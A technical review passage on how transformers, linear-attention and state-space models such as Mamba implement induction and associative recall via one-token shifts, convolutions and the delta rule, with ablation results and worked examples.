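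In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt reach a similar conclusion by disabling heads in 12 trained models. Learning from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads. But many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so induction may still help a model develop them. The smeared-key experiment is therefore good evidence about what causes the early improvement in copying, but it provides little evidence about how large models learn tasks from examples.

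### Similar loss, different algorithms

Smeared keys and a second layer each make induction possible, but a model with either may learn something else if the data allow it. A small replication published online shows this with 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. The models had no MLP layers, a width of 32 and four heads per layer. A model with one layer and smeared keys reached a test loss of 1.24, and one with two ordinary layers reached 1.40.

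Neither model had fully solved the task. The first block is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have to guess among 26 letters there, for a loss of 3.26 nats per letter. It would make no errors after that, so its average loss would be between 0.7 and 0.8. The two models' scores imply that they gave the correct letters in the later blocks a probability of roughly 40% to 60%.

Both models also did worse on sequences with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, where their loss rose to 2.31. The experimenter had predicted this from the weights, which lower the probability of the current letter, so the model rarely repeats it. Some of the increase is unavoidable for a head that matches only one letter, because in AABBCC an A can be followed by either A or B.

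The models behaved very differently on sequences unlike those in training. The experimenter began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST and ABCDEF, and measured the loss on the next 12 letters when they repeated either the first block or the second:

| Next 12 letters | One smeared layer | Two ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|
| First block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Second block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

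An induction head should do well in both cases, since it can find almost every letter's successor in the block where that letter first appeared, and the smeared model did do well in both. The two-layer model strongly predicted that the first block would return, and when the second block returned instead, its loss was almost twice that of random guessing. It had enough layers for the standard induction circuit, but it can't have been relying on that circuit alone. The experimenter suggested, with little confidence, that the model suppressed the most recent letters and copied from the earliest occurrence.

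The fixed block length makes such alternatives possible. In a sequence that repeats every six letters, the next letter is always the one five places before the current letter, so a head can find it by position without matching anything. The experimenter concluded that two of the smeared model's heads did this. These two heads can't explain all of the model's behaviour, because copying from five places back would give six wrong letters when the first block returned, and a loss of 0.99 is too low for that.

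Varying the block length makes the positional shortcut less precise but doesn't eliminate it. *1 layer induction heads and some research* used repeated blocks of 16 to 48 tokens, and an ordinary one-layer model spread its attention over positions about one block back. This lowered its loss on the repeated part from about 5.7 to 2.8, but its induction score stayed near 0.06. A large drop in loss on repetitive data is therefore poor evidence of an induction head.

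Attention patterns can help tell such models apart. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) finds, on a synthetic task, that these patterns can reveal which algorithm a model follows, and so how it will handle unfamiliar inputs, even when the model doesn't use the patterns to carry it out. The smeared models of Olsson and colleagues are less likely to have learned a positional shortcut, because they were trained on ordinary text, where repetitions occur at irregular distances.

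## Other one-token shifts: keys, values and short convolutions

Smeared keys leave the values alone, and the two weights in each mixture must sum to one. KV shifting attention, the design in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, also mixes neighbouring values and lets all the weights vary freely:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \tilde{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}.$$

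Each head learns its own four numbers, except that heads sharing one set of keys and values, as in many recent models, also share these numbers. Training starts with $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ at random values between 0 and 1, $\alpha_2 = 1-\alpha_1$ and $\beta_2 = 1-\beta_1$. The sums can then move away from one, and some weights become negative.

A head does induction when $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. The position of B then has the key of A and the value of B. Causal masking doesn't allow the value of B to be moved back to the position of A instead, because position $i$ can attend to itself and its value would then contain token $i+1$, which the model has to predict. Pairing the key of token $i-1$ with the value of token $i$ links the same two tokens at a position where both are already known.

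The value weights also allow the reverse. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 1$ and the other two set to zero, a head finds A and returns the token before it, which does not help with induction.

### One layer of width d

The theorem about this design uses the induction function of Wang and colleagues with an added ALiBi penalty:

$$\mathrm{IH}(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\Big(\frac{x_L^\top x_{s-1}}{\sigma} - m\,(L-s)\Big)\, x_s .$$

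A small $\sigma$ makes the match sharper, and $m$ favours recent matches. One layer with one shifted head and width $d$ computes this function exactly. The proof uses the four weights given above and sets all the projection matrices to the identity. It also puts the factor $1/\sigma$ into a value weight, but this factor belongs in the scores. The two-layer construction described earlier needs width $2d$ and always leaves a small error.

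"Exactly" is slightly too strong, because the sum leaves out the first and current positions, while an ordinary causal mask lets the head attend to both. When there is a sharp match elsewhere, those two positions receive almost no attention, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

The design saves width because a shifted head mixes A into its own key, so the residual stream needn't store information about A, which may not help predict what follows B. However, the theorem only compares two constructions and doesn't prove that ordinary attention needs at least $2d$.

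### Tests on random sequences

To test depth, the paper trained Llama-style models of width 1,024 on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Whenever a token recurred in a sequence, its successor was the same as before. One ordinary layer had great difficulty with the task. One shifted layer and two ordinary layers learned it perfectly, but the shifted layer learned it much faster with half the parameters. Four ordinary layers learned no faster than two. Extra depth therefore did not provide the shifted model's speed, which agrees with the weak effect of depth on timing in language models.

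Part of the speed may come from random initialization. If $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ are independent and uniform, about one head in 16 starts with $\alpha_1$ below a quarter and $\beta_1$ above three quarters, which is already close to the induction setting. The standard two-head circuit doesn't get this advantage from its initialization.

The width test compared a model with one shifted layer to a model with two ordinary layers at smaller hidden sizes. At a width of 8, the two-layer model learned very poorly. This fits the idea that the standard circuit fails at small widths because it must store two tokens in one vector, although the models also differed in depth.

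In another task, the model had to memorise about 200 fixed triples and predict the third token from the first two. This requires information about a neighbouring token but no search through the context, and KV shifting neither helped nor hurt. One ordinary attention layer can already do this task, so the result suggests that the shift helps where it saves a layer.

The second task was the $k$-hop induction of Sanford and colleagues. With five layers, the ordinary model got much worse beyond 8 hops, while the shifted model still had a small error at 16. Saving one layer would produce this difference, because the doubling construction needs $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, which is five for 8 hops and six for 16. If the first hop takes one layer instead of two, five layers are enough for 16 hops.

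### KV shifting in pretraining

Baichuan, the company behind the paper, trained models with 2.9 and 19 billion parameters, each with and without the shift. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks at three points in training.

| Model | Training tokens | Ordinary | Shifted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9B | 340 billion | 32.48 | 36.46 | 3.98 |
| 2.9B | 420 billion | 34.08 | 36.55 | 2.47 |
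| 2.9B | 500 billion | 36.45 | 38.57 | 2.12 |
| 19B | 160 billion | 36.43 | 37.74 | 1.31 |
| 19B | 180 billion | 36.83 | 37.74 | 0.91 |
| 19B | 200 billion | 38.06 | 38.83 | 0.77 |

The shifted models were ahead throughout, but their lead shrank during training at both sizes. The paper argues that some advantage would remain after full convergence. The scores are at least as consistent with the shifted models learning the same things sooner, and it's hard to conclude more from three noisy checkpoints per size.

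On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the shift raised the 2.9B models' scores by 4.0 points without worked examples and 3.6 with five when the prompt listed the answer options. It added 1.8 points when the models had to evaluate each answer separately, without a list. Copying could plausibly help a model compare listed options, but it's harder to see how it would help with the second format, so induction probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

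The learned weights support the same conclusion. The 2.9B model has 128 sets of keys and values, and the next table groups them by which of the two weights is larger.

| | Own key has the larger weight | Previous key has the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Own value has the larger weight** | 50 | 17 |
| **Previous value has the larger weight** | 9 | 52 |

The 17 heads in the upper right have the arrangement that induction needs. In one of them, the key weights are 0.08 and 0.43 and the value weights are 0.34 and −0.15, so when the head finds A, it copies B and subtracts some of A. Of the 128 heads, 102 take key and value mainly from the same token, as ordinary attention does. Random initialization would put about 32 heads in each cell on average, so training seems to have moved more heads out of the induction arrangement than into it. Seventeen may be enough, since even ordinary models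 need few induction heads. The count doesn't show that any of the 17 does induction, because a head can use a shifted key for other purposes.

In further runs with 1.5 billion parameters, forcing the weights to stay between 0 and 1 didn't help, and neither did extending the shift to two or three positions back. The second result makes sense if the benefit comes from basic induction, which needs a shift of only one position. From runs that removed the shift from the keys or the values, the paper concluded that it matters for a head to be able to find one token and return the token just before or after it. Induction uses only the token after, so this again suggests that the shift helps with more than induction.

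The shift may also help by making training smoother. At a learning rate of 0.01, the ordinary 1.5B model diverged with all five random seeds, while the shifted model diverged with none. The shift helped most in the 2.9B models, which were trained at a higher learning rate than the 19B models.

Apart from such checks with several seeds, the paper reports only one run of nearly every experiment, and outsiders can't repeat the main comparison because the pretraining data are private. A more direct test of induction would be to train both designs with copyable tokens excluded from the loss, a method Şahin and colleagues used. If the shifted model kept its lead, most of that lead would have to come from something other than induction.

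### Momentum attention

Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, adds to each query and key its change since the previous position, by analogy with velocity in physics, and leaves the values alone:

$$\tilde{q}_i = q_i + \gamma\,(q_i - q_{i-1}), \qquad \tilde{k}_j = k_j + \gamma\,(k_j - k_{j-1}).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength. The score then has four terms:

$$\tilde{q}_i \cdot \tilde{k}_j = (1+\gamma)^2\, q_i \cdot k_j \;-\; \gamma(1+\gamma)\, q_i \cdot k_{j-1} \;-\; \gamma(1+\gamma)\, q_{i-1} \cdot k_j \;+\; \gamma^2\, q_{i-1} \cdot k_{j-1}.$$

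Induction needs the second term, which compares the current token with the one before the attended token, but this term has a minus sign for positive $\gamma$. Maitra's argument that one layer can do induction relies instead on the last term, which is large when the tokens before the two positions match. In X A B … X A, the last term is largest at the earlier A, so a head that followed it would copy A instead of B.

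The design can still work, because the model learns its query and key matrices and can reverse the sign. Suppose the context lists names, each followed by a number, and ends by repeating one of the names. If the matrices give −1 for two identical names and 0 for every other pair, the number after the earlier copy of that name scores $\gamma(1+\gamma)$, the earlier copy scores $-(1+\gamma)^2$, and the other names and numbers score 0. If the match is strong enough, the head attends to the right number.

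Maitra's experiment supports this possibility. A one-layer model with 53,952 parameters reached 83.4% on associative recall, where random guessing would give 1.56%. With $\gamma = 0$, which removes only the shift, the same model reached 1.2%. The task consists entirely of recall, so here the gain must come from better recall.

The baseline's 1.56% is surprisingly low, though. Ordinary one-layer models can do much better than guessing on similar tasks, as Bietti and colleagues' model did. Picking at random from the answers in the context should also beat 1.56%, unless the context contained nearly every possible answer. The ordinary model may therefore have trained badly, in which case the 82-point difference overstates what the shift adds.

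Maitra also finds that the best strength falls with the number of layers $N$, roughly as $4.17\,N^{-0.74}$, from 4.17 for one layer to about 1.5 for four. This is consistent with deeper models being increasingly able to get the previous token from an earlier layer. On general-purpose tasks, a momentum model with 125 million parameters had a validation loss within about 2.9% of that of an ordinary model with 350 million. This is weak evidence about induction, since any improvement in prediction would narrow the gap.

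### Mixing attention scores

A head can also mix the scores after it has compared queries with keys. In the design of Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, each head replaces the score $a_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ with a weighted sum of the scores around it:

$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \sum_{i'} \sum_{j'} \theta_{i',j'}\; a_{i-i',\,j-j'} .$$

The head learns the grid of weights $\theta$. In the main experiments, the grid covers six queries (the current one and the five before it) and eleven keys centred on position $j$. A mask keeps out future tokens.

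If $\theta_{0,1} = 1$ and all other weights are zero, the new score is $q_i \cdot k_{j-1}$, so one layer can do induction, as it can with fully smeared keys. Also setting $\theta_{1,2} = 1$ adds $q_{i-1} \cdot k_{j-2}$, which compares the token before the current one with the token two places before $j$. One head in one layer then matches two tokens in order. Some trained heads learned similar diagonal grids. In a test where the model had to recall a city's "magic number" from a long text, one such head attended most to the sentence about the right city.

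Golovneva and colleagues instead wanted to let a head search for several things at once. Their small test task lists blocks of random letters and asks for the block that contains two given letters in any order. When four-layer models had to output the whole block of five letters, those with multi-token attention made errors in 0.1% of cases and those with ordinary attention in 51.6%. The ordinary models' error rate varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 43 points. The task tests whether a head can combine two clues, which basic induction doesn't require.

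In larger models, most of the improvement seems to come from other parts of the design. Models with 880 million parameters also mixed the attention weights of pairs of heads and normalised each head's output. On 105 billion tokens of text, they reached these perplexities:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 11.25 |
| Mixing over positions, with normalisation | 11.23 |
| Mixing over positions and heads, without normalisation | 11.16 |
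| Mixing over positions and heads, with normalisation | 11.09 |

Only the mixing over positions can supply the shift, so the most useful ablation here is the one without head mixing, which improved perplexity by just 0.02. A larger grid of 8 queries by 13 keys did worse than the ordinary transformer, with a perplexity of 11.31. The ablation gives little reason to credit the gain to easier induction, which isn't surprising because a model of this size has enough layers to form ordinary induction heads.

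Retrieval may depend more on mixing over positions. When six facts were hidden in a 2,000-token text, the version without normalisation retrieved 77.4% of them and the ordinary model 44.7%. But the ablations measure only perplexity, so they don't show how much mixing heads contributed to retrieval.

### Short convolutions throughout the model

Canon layers mix neighbouring positions in more places. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives them the form

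$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r}.$$

Here $h_t$ is a vector somewhere inside the model at position $t$, $w_r$ holds the learned weights for the position $r$ steps back, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The formula is a short convolution over four positions with the original vector added back. Each entry has its own weights, whereas KV shifting uses the same weights for every entry of a key. Some entries can therefore carry information about the current token and others about the previous one, much as the two halves of the vector do in the two-layer circuit. Allen-Zhu reports that giving all entries the same weights, such as 0.4 for the previous position and 0.2 for the one before that, can make a model worse.

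Within a block, Canon layers can be placed before attention (A), on the queries, keys and values (B), before the MLP (C), and inside the MLP (D). A and B give a head direct access to the previous token, so one attention layer can do induction. C and D come after attention. They can help the MLP write a record of the previous token into the residual stream, but only the next layer's heads can use it.

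In a simple copying test over 500 tokens, one ordinary layer needed a width of 128. Two ordinary layers, or one layer with Canon, reached 100% with a width of 16. We would expect roughly this from the one-layer lower bound.

The larger gains came on a task in which the context lists the links of a random permutation and the model must name the $k$-th successor of an item without writing out the steps. After training on up to 8 hops, an ordinary transformer had almost no success even at 4, while one with Canon layers got more than half right at 8. Allen-Zhu argues that saving one attention layer can't explain an improvement of two to four times. This argument isn't conclusive by itself, because one extra layer doubles the number of hops in the doubling construction. But that construction needs only four layers for 4 hops, and these models had 8 or 12, so the ordinary model probably had enough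 layers and failed to learn how to use them.

Two comparisons distinguish the effect of the first shift from that of the others. When Allen-Zhu put Canon layers in the first block only, the model recovered a small fraction of the gain, even though this placement already gives every later layer a record of the previous token, which is enough for basic induction. In some runs, Canon greatly improved the learning curves for 2 to 16 hops but barely changed the curve for one hop. One hop is ordinary associative recall, which an eight-layer model learns easily with or without Canon.

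Allen-Zhu proposes that Canon layers speed up learning in stages. To learn $k$ hops, a model must adjust what its lower layers store at earlier tokens, and Canon layers give the training signal a direct path back to those tokens. Attention provides such a path only after the model has learned which tokens to attend to. The comparisons are consistent with this explanation, but also with a simpler one in which heads in later layers use the mixed keys for matching. Each further hop is also a match, so the task can't fully separate local mixing from induction.

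Other ablations suggest that Canon layers have a broad benefit. They worked well at A and C alone, and at every place except B, so the model doesn't need a convolution on the keys themselves. Both versions clearly outperformed Primer, an earlier form of convolution-augmented attention that convolves only the queries, keys and values and doesn't add the original vector back. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights gave large gains. Canon layers also raised NoPE transformers from near-zero performance to about the level of RoPE models with Canon, a much larger improvement than ALiBi gave. In a NoPE model, the convolutions provide information about word order at every layer, as well as the shift needed for induction. NoPE models benefited least when only the first block had Canon layers.

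In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested the design in Llama-style models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. The earlier study had found no clear gain for RoPE models on web text at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The newer recipe also applies RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the reduction in tokens is the combined effect of both changes.

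A retrieval test in the same study suggests that basic recall isn't the main source of the saving. The model reads five people's birth years and must repeat one of them after a stretch of unrelated text. Transformers with and without Canon all scored at least 99.5% when that stretch was 500 tokens long. At 4,000 tokens, the recipe raised accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters from 39.8% to 93.1%. However, those prompts could exceed the 4,096-token training context, and reduced RoPE is known to help with longer texts. Testing a model with Canon and full RoPE on the same prompts would show which change was responsible.

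Two very large open models, Inkling from Thinking Machines and Marin 535B, now use short convolutions on their keys. The Inkling guide from vLLM, a program for running language models, lists four convolutions per layer, each covering four tokens. They act on the keys, the values, the attention output and the output of the experts that replace the MLP. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, the convolutions are meant to relieve attention and the experts of local work, a broader aim than induction. With convolved keys, any attention layer in Inkling could do induction alone. But the model also replaces RoPE with a learned bias for distance, which makes an ordinary previous-token head easy to form. Training Inkling with the other three convolutions but not the one on the keys would show how much its induction heads depend on that one.

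## How recurrent and state-space models perform induction

A short convolution can also supply the shift in a model that has no attention. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions, so a head can search through them when A appears again. A recurrent model instead keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. It must store the fact that B followed A before A appears again, in a form that can be retrieved using A.

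### A state that stores pairs

Linear attention is the simplest model that can do this. It leaves out the softmax, and the sum over earlier positions then reduces to a single matrix that the layer updates as it goes. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, set out the recurrence, which amounts to

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (k_i \cdot q_t)\, v_i .$$

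The state $S_t$ starts at zero, and $o_t$ is the layer's output. If a key $k$ has length 1, the matrix $v k^\top$ gives $v$ when multiplied by $k$ and zero when multiplied by any vector perpendicular to $k$. The state therefore works like a lookup table that maps keys to values.

In the first layer, $k_t$ and $v_t$ both come from the token at position $t$, so the table pairs each token with itself. Looking up A returns A, which is useless for induction. The remedy is to pair the current value with the previous token's key:

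$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_{t-1}^\top .$$

Looking up A now returns the token that followed it, so one layer can do induction. The table shows what each version adds to the state for the sequence A B C A.

| Position | Token | Added without the shift | Added with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $v(A)\,k(A)^\top$ | nothing |
| 2 | B | $v(B)\,k(B)^\top$ | $v(B)\,k(A)^\top$ |
| 3 | C | $v(C)\,k(C)^\top$ | $v(C)\,k(B)^\top$ |
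| 4 | A | $v(A)\,k(A)^\top$ | $v(A)\,k(C)^\top$ |

At position 4 the query is $k(A)$. If the three keys are perpendicular, the unshifted state returns $2v(A)$ and the shifted one returns $v(B)$. With one coordinate per token, the shifted state is

$$S_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the columns stand for the keys A, B and C and the rows for the values A, B and C. The first column says that B has followed A once. If B had followed A three times and C once, the column would read 0, 3, 1. The state is a table of how often each token has followed each other token.

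The unshifted state only counts how often each token has occurred. The sequences A B C D A and C B A D A, on which the one-layer attention head failed earlier, produce the same state, so the layer can't predict B after the first and D after the second.

Many designs add a forget gate, which multiplies the old state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 before each update. The gate makes older tokens fade, but the update still pairs each token with itself. With this gate, a first layer can act as a rough previous-token head if it uses the same key and query for every token. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the output contains the current token with weight 1, the previous one with weight 0.1 and the one before that with weight 0.01. A second layer can subtract the current token, which is also in the residual stream, and 90% of what remains is the previous token. Two recurrent layers can therefore do induction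 without any built-in shift, though the second layer has to amplify the previous token because its weight is small.

### Interference and the delta rule

The lookup is exact only if the keys are perpendicular. Suppose that B follows A and E follows D, and that $k(A) \cdot k(D) = 0.6$. Looking up A then returns $v(B) + 0.6\,v(E)$. Softmax attention separates such keys much better because it exponentiates the scores. With a match strength of 10, the two positions score 10 and 6, so the right one gets about 55 times as much attention, compared with about 1.7 times in linear attention.

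Repetition makes this worse. If the text contains A B a second time, looking up D returns $1.2\,v(B) + v(E)$, so the layer predicts B after D even though B has never followed D.

The delta rule addresses this by first looking up what the state already returns for a key and then storing only the correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \big(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\big) k_t^\top .$$

The number $\beta_t$ sets how much of the error the layer corrects. For induction, $k_{t-1}$ again replaces $k_t$. The table follows the example with $\beta = 1$. It omits the other pairs in the text, whose keys we assume are perpendicular to these two.

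| Text so far | Rule | Looking up A | Looking up D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B … D E | additive | 1 B + 0.6 E | 0.6 B + 1 E |
| A B … D E | delta | 0.64 B + 0.6 E | 1 E |
| A B … D E … A B | additive | 2 B + 0.6 E | 1.2 B + 1 E |
| A B … D E … A B | delta | 1 B | 0.22 B + 0.64 E |

The delta rule always retrieves the latest pair exactly, but storing that pair makes lookups of older pairs with similar keys somewhat less accurate. After the first two pairs, it looks up A less accurately than simple addition does. It does better than addition when pairs recur, because each repetition corrects the remaining error instead of adding to it.

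It also changes what the layer predicts when A has had several successors. With $\beta = 1$, a new successor replaces the old one, so the layer returns the token that followed the most recent A. Sanford and colleagues used this strict version of the task. Simple addition returns all the successors, weighted by count, which is roughly what an ordinary induction head does when it spreads its attention over several matches.

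### H3 and RWKV

Linear attention as defined above has no shift, so practical designs have to add one. Many of these designs are state-space models, which are recurrent models with a linear state update. H3, a state-space design from 2023, has a separate stage for the purpose. Its shift layer holds the last few keys. At each token it moves every key back one place, drops the oldest and passes on a learned combination of the rest. A second layer then stores the result with the current value:

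$$\bar{k}_t = \sum_{r=0}^{m-1} c_r \odot k_{t-r}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{s \le t} f(t-s) \odot v_s \bar{k}_s^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t .$$

If $c_1$ is 1 and the other weights are 0, $\bar{k}_t$ is the previous token's key. The function $f$, which is learned in training, sets how quickly a stored pair fades. It depends only on the pair's age, so H3 can't keep some pairs longer than others based on their content.

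RWKV, a recurrent language model from the same year, gets the shift from an operation called token shift. Before computing a key, it mixes the current vector with the previous one:

$$k_t = W_K\big(\mu_K \odot x_t + (1-\mu_K) \odot x_{t-1}\big).$$

Values have their own mixing vector $\mu_V$, and so does the component that acts as the query. A layer with $\mu_K = 0$ and $\mu_V = 1$ pairs the previous token's key with the current token's value. This closely resembles smeared keys, except that RWKV mixes the vectors before the projection and gives each entry its own weight.

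The original RWKV includes the shift, but it isn't equivalent to the layer in the example. Its state holds a running average of the values in each channel, weighted by the keys, and a gate computed from the current token controls how much of each channel passes through. It therefore can't directly compare a query with stored keys. Later versions use a matrix as the state, as linear attention does.

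### Mamba's convolution and gates

Mamba, probably the best-known state-space model, passes its input through a short convolution over four positions and then updates its state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write the update as

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t .$$

Here $x_t$ acts as the value, $B_t$ as the key and $C_t$ as the query. The model computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the gate $\Delta_t$ from the current input. A large $\Delta_t$ nearly erases the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a small one preserves the state and writes little of the current token. If $A = -1$, a gate of 5 leaves 0.7% of the old state, and keeping 90% of a stored pair over the next 500 tokens requires gates that average about 0.0002.

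The convolution's weights differ between channels, as in Canon layers, so the key can draw on the previous token and the value on the current one. Without the convolution, both would come from the same token, as in unshifted linear attention.

Yarden and colleagues showed that the gates at a few tokens can determine whether a model can retrieve a pair later. They gave two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a name, then a list of names and phone numbers, and asked for the number that went with the name. Accuracy was much higher when a flag word marked the right entry. When they copied the gate values at the number's ten tokens from a run with the flag into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level with the flag. Copying the gates the other way removed the advantage. However, a gate can respond only to its own layer's input, and in these models that input did not reflect which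 entry mattered until several layers in.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) trained two-layer models on a synthetic induction task with 256 tokens per sequence and a vocabulary of 16. The Mamba model solved the task perfectly at every length tested from 64 to 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. No other method worked beyond twice the training length, although memory limits prevented tests of the attention models above 16,384 tokens.

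The result shows that the gates can protect a stored token for a very long time, but the task requires the state to store little, because 16 symbols allow at most 16 different keys. Other versions of the task are just as small. In *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025), the vocabulary has seven symbols and a single trigger sequence appears exactly twice among random ones, so a model can get a perfect score by remembering only what followed the trigger.

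### Taking the convolution away

If the convolution supplies the shift, a one-layer Mamba should fail without it. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, tested this on random Markov chains, with a new chain for each sequence. With a vocabulary of $V$ symbols, the best estimate that the context allows for the probability of $j$ coming next is

$$P(j) = \frac{n_j + \beta}{n + V\beta},$$

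where $n$ is how often the current symbol has occurred before and $n_j$ how often $j$ came next. The constant $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the one in the delta rule, reflects how the chains were drawn and keeps unseen symbols from getting a probability of zero. With two symbols and $\beta = 1$, a successor that came up three times out of four gets $4/6$.

A one-layer Mamba-2, a later version of the model, matched this estimate closely, while a one-layer transformer failed. Mamba-2 also failed when Bondaschi and colleagues removed only the convolution. When they instead kept the convolution and removed the nonlinear functions and the multiplicative output gate, the reduced model did as well as the full one.

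They also worked out how the reduced model can give the exact answer for chains of order 1. With a window of two positions, the layer adds a fixed matrix to its state for each transition from $i$ to $j$. The query for the current symbol then cancels every transition that doesn't start from that symbol and leaves the counts $n_j$. This is the shifted table from the example above. In trained models, as the construction requires, the factor that multiplies the old state stayed close to 1, so earlier transitions barely faded, and the keys of irrelevant transitions were nearly perpendicular to the query.

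For chains of order $k$, the model needed a window of at least $k+1$ positions. Mamba's usual window of four is therefore enough to match three tokens in a single layer, although the state then needs room for every three-token history.

When the chains changed at random points within a sequence, and a special symbol marked each change, the gates became active. The factor dropped to zero at the special symbol and then returned to one, which cleared the old counts when they stopped being useful.

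In small language models trained on Wikipedia text, adding the convolution lowered perplexity from 30.68 to 27.55 for Mamba-2, but only from 29.28 to 28.67 for a transformer. The benefit shrank in deeper models. Bondaschi and colleagues suggest that other Mamba layers take over the convolution's role. This explanation fits the earlier calculation, where a layer with a strong forget gate acts as a previous-token head.

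### Following the key through the model

An ablation shows that a model needs the convolution, but not what the model uses it for. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) traced the information directly in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models of several architectures on associative recall, with 32 key-value pairs in each context and a vocabulary of 8,192. In a short version of the task, the context is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, the query is C and the answer is 3.

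Their intervention first replaces the earlier C with another key, so the model can no longer answer. They then restore the original vector at one position, between the first and second layers, and check whether the correct answer returns. If restoring the vector at the 3 brings back the answer, the first layer must have written a record of C there, as a previous-token head does. If only restoring the vector at the final query brings it back, the first layer has already done the whole task. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models of width 256.

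| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers, so its first layer does the shift and its second does the matching. Mamba and DeltaNet (linear attention with the delta rule) complete the task within one layer.

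H3 failed at every width despite its shift layer. Hyena, which is built mainly on long convolutions but also contains a short one, did poorly too. A built-in shift is evidently not enough by itself. The experiment doesn't show why H3 failed, but possible reasons include the size of its state, its fixed rate of forgetting and the difficulty of training it.

Arora and colleagues varied the convolution in Mamba's single layer to see what happens inside it. Mamba failed to learn the task without a convolution or with a window of one position. Performance jumped when the window grew to two positions, the smallest size that includes the previous token.

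They then restored the output of the convolution at single positions. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to any degree, the convolution carried the key's information to the next key, not to the value as they had expected. In the example, the link between C and 3 forms at F. Since a window of two can't reach from F back to C, the models with the shorter window presumably form the link at 3. Training seems to lead Mamba to store the link one position later, though the task doesn't require it.

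### One position late

Pretrained Mamba models behave the same way. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the induction circuit in a 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba model. They used random sequences of the form A B … A, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As, and replaced one internal quantity at a time with its value from a run in which B was a different token.

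Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had the next most consistent effect, which was at most 2. Within layer 17, the input to the state mattered only at the position right after B, where replacing it lowered the logit by 9 to 17. One step earlier, among the vectors that enter the convolution, those at the positions of A and B both mattered. The convolution therefore collects A and B and writes the pair into the state at the token after B.

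Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had already seen this delay in a different task. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), they gave a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters short stories to complete. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model has to name Lucas as the recipient. Layer 39 was a bottleneck for the task. They corrupted the terms of its convolution one at a time, and the one that mattered was the term that carries each name forward to the next token's position.

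They also recorded what enters the layer's state update at those positions, after the convolution, and averaged it for each name. Then they subtracted one name's average and added another's. This changed the model's answer to the new name more than 95% of the time, so layer 39 seems to read the names from the positions after them. The result suggests that the delay is a general feature of how Mamba stores tokens, although the task isn't induction, because the model has to find the name that *doesn't* recur.

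No one has explained the delay, and Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that Mamba could write the pair without it. The delay does very little harm, because Mamba updates its state before reading it. In A B A, the pair A B enters the state at the second A, where it can already be used to predict the next token. Only the pair formed by the current token and its predecessor arrives too late, and that pair is relevant only when the two tokens are the same.

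Mamba can also do some tasks without the convolution. Arora and colleagues devised a second recall task in which the distance between a key and its value varies, as it does between "John" and "chicken" in "John had some chicken" and "John decided to have chicken". Mamba models without a convolution still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4% at width 256. This time, restoring the vector at the value repaired most of the damage, so these models had learned the same two-layer circuit as transformers.

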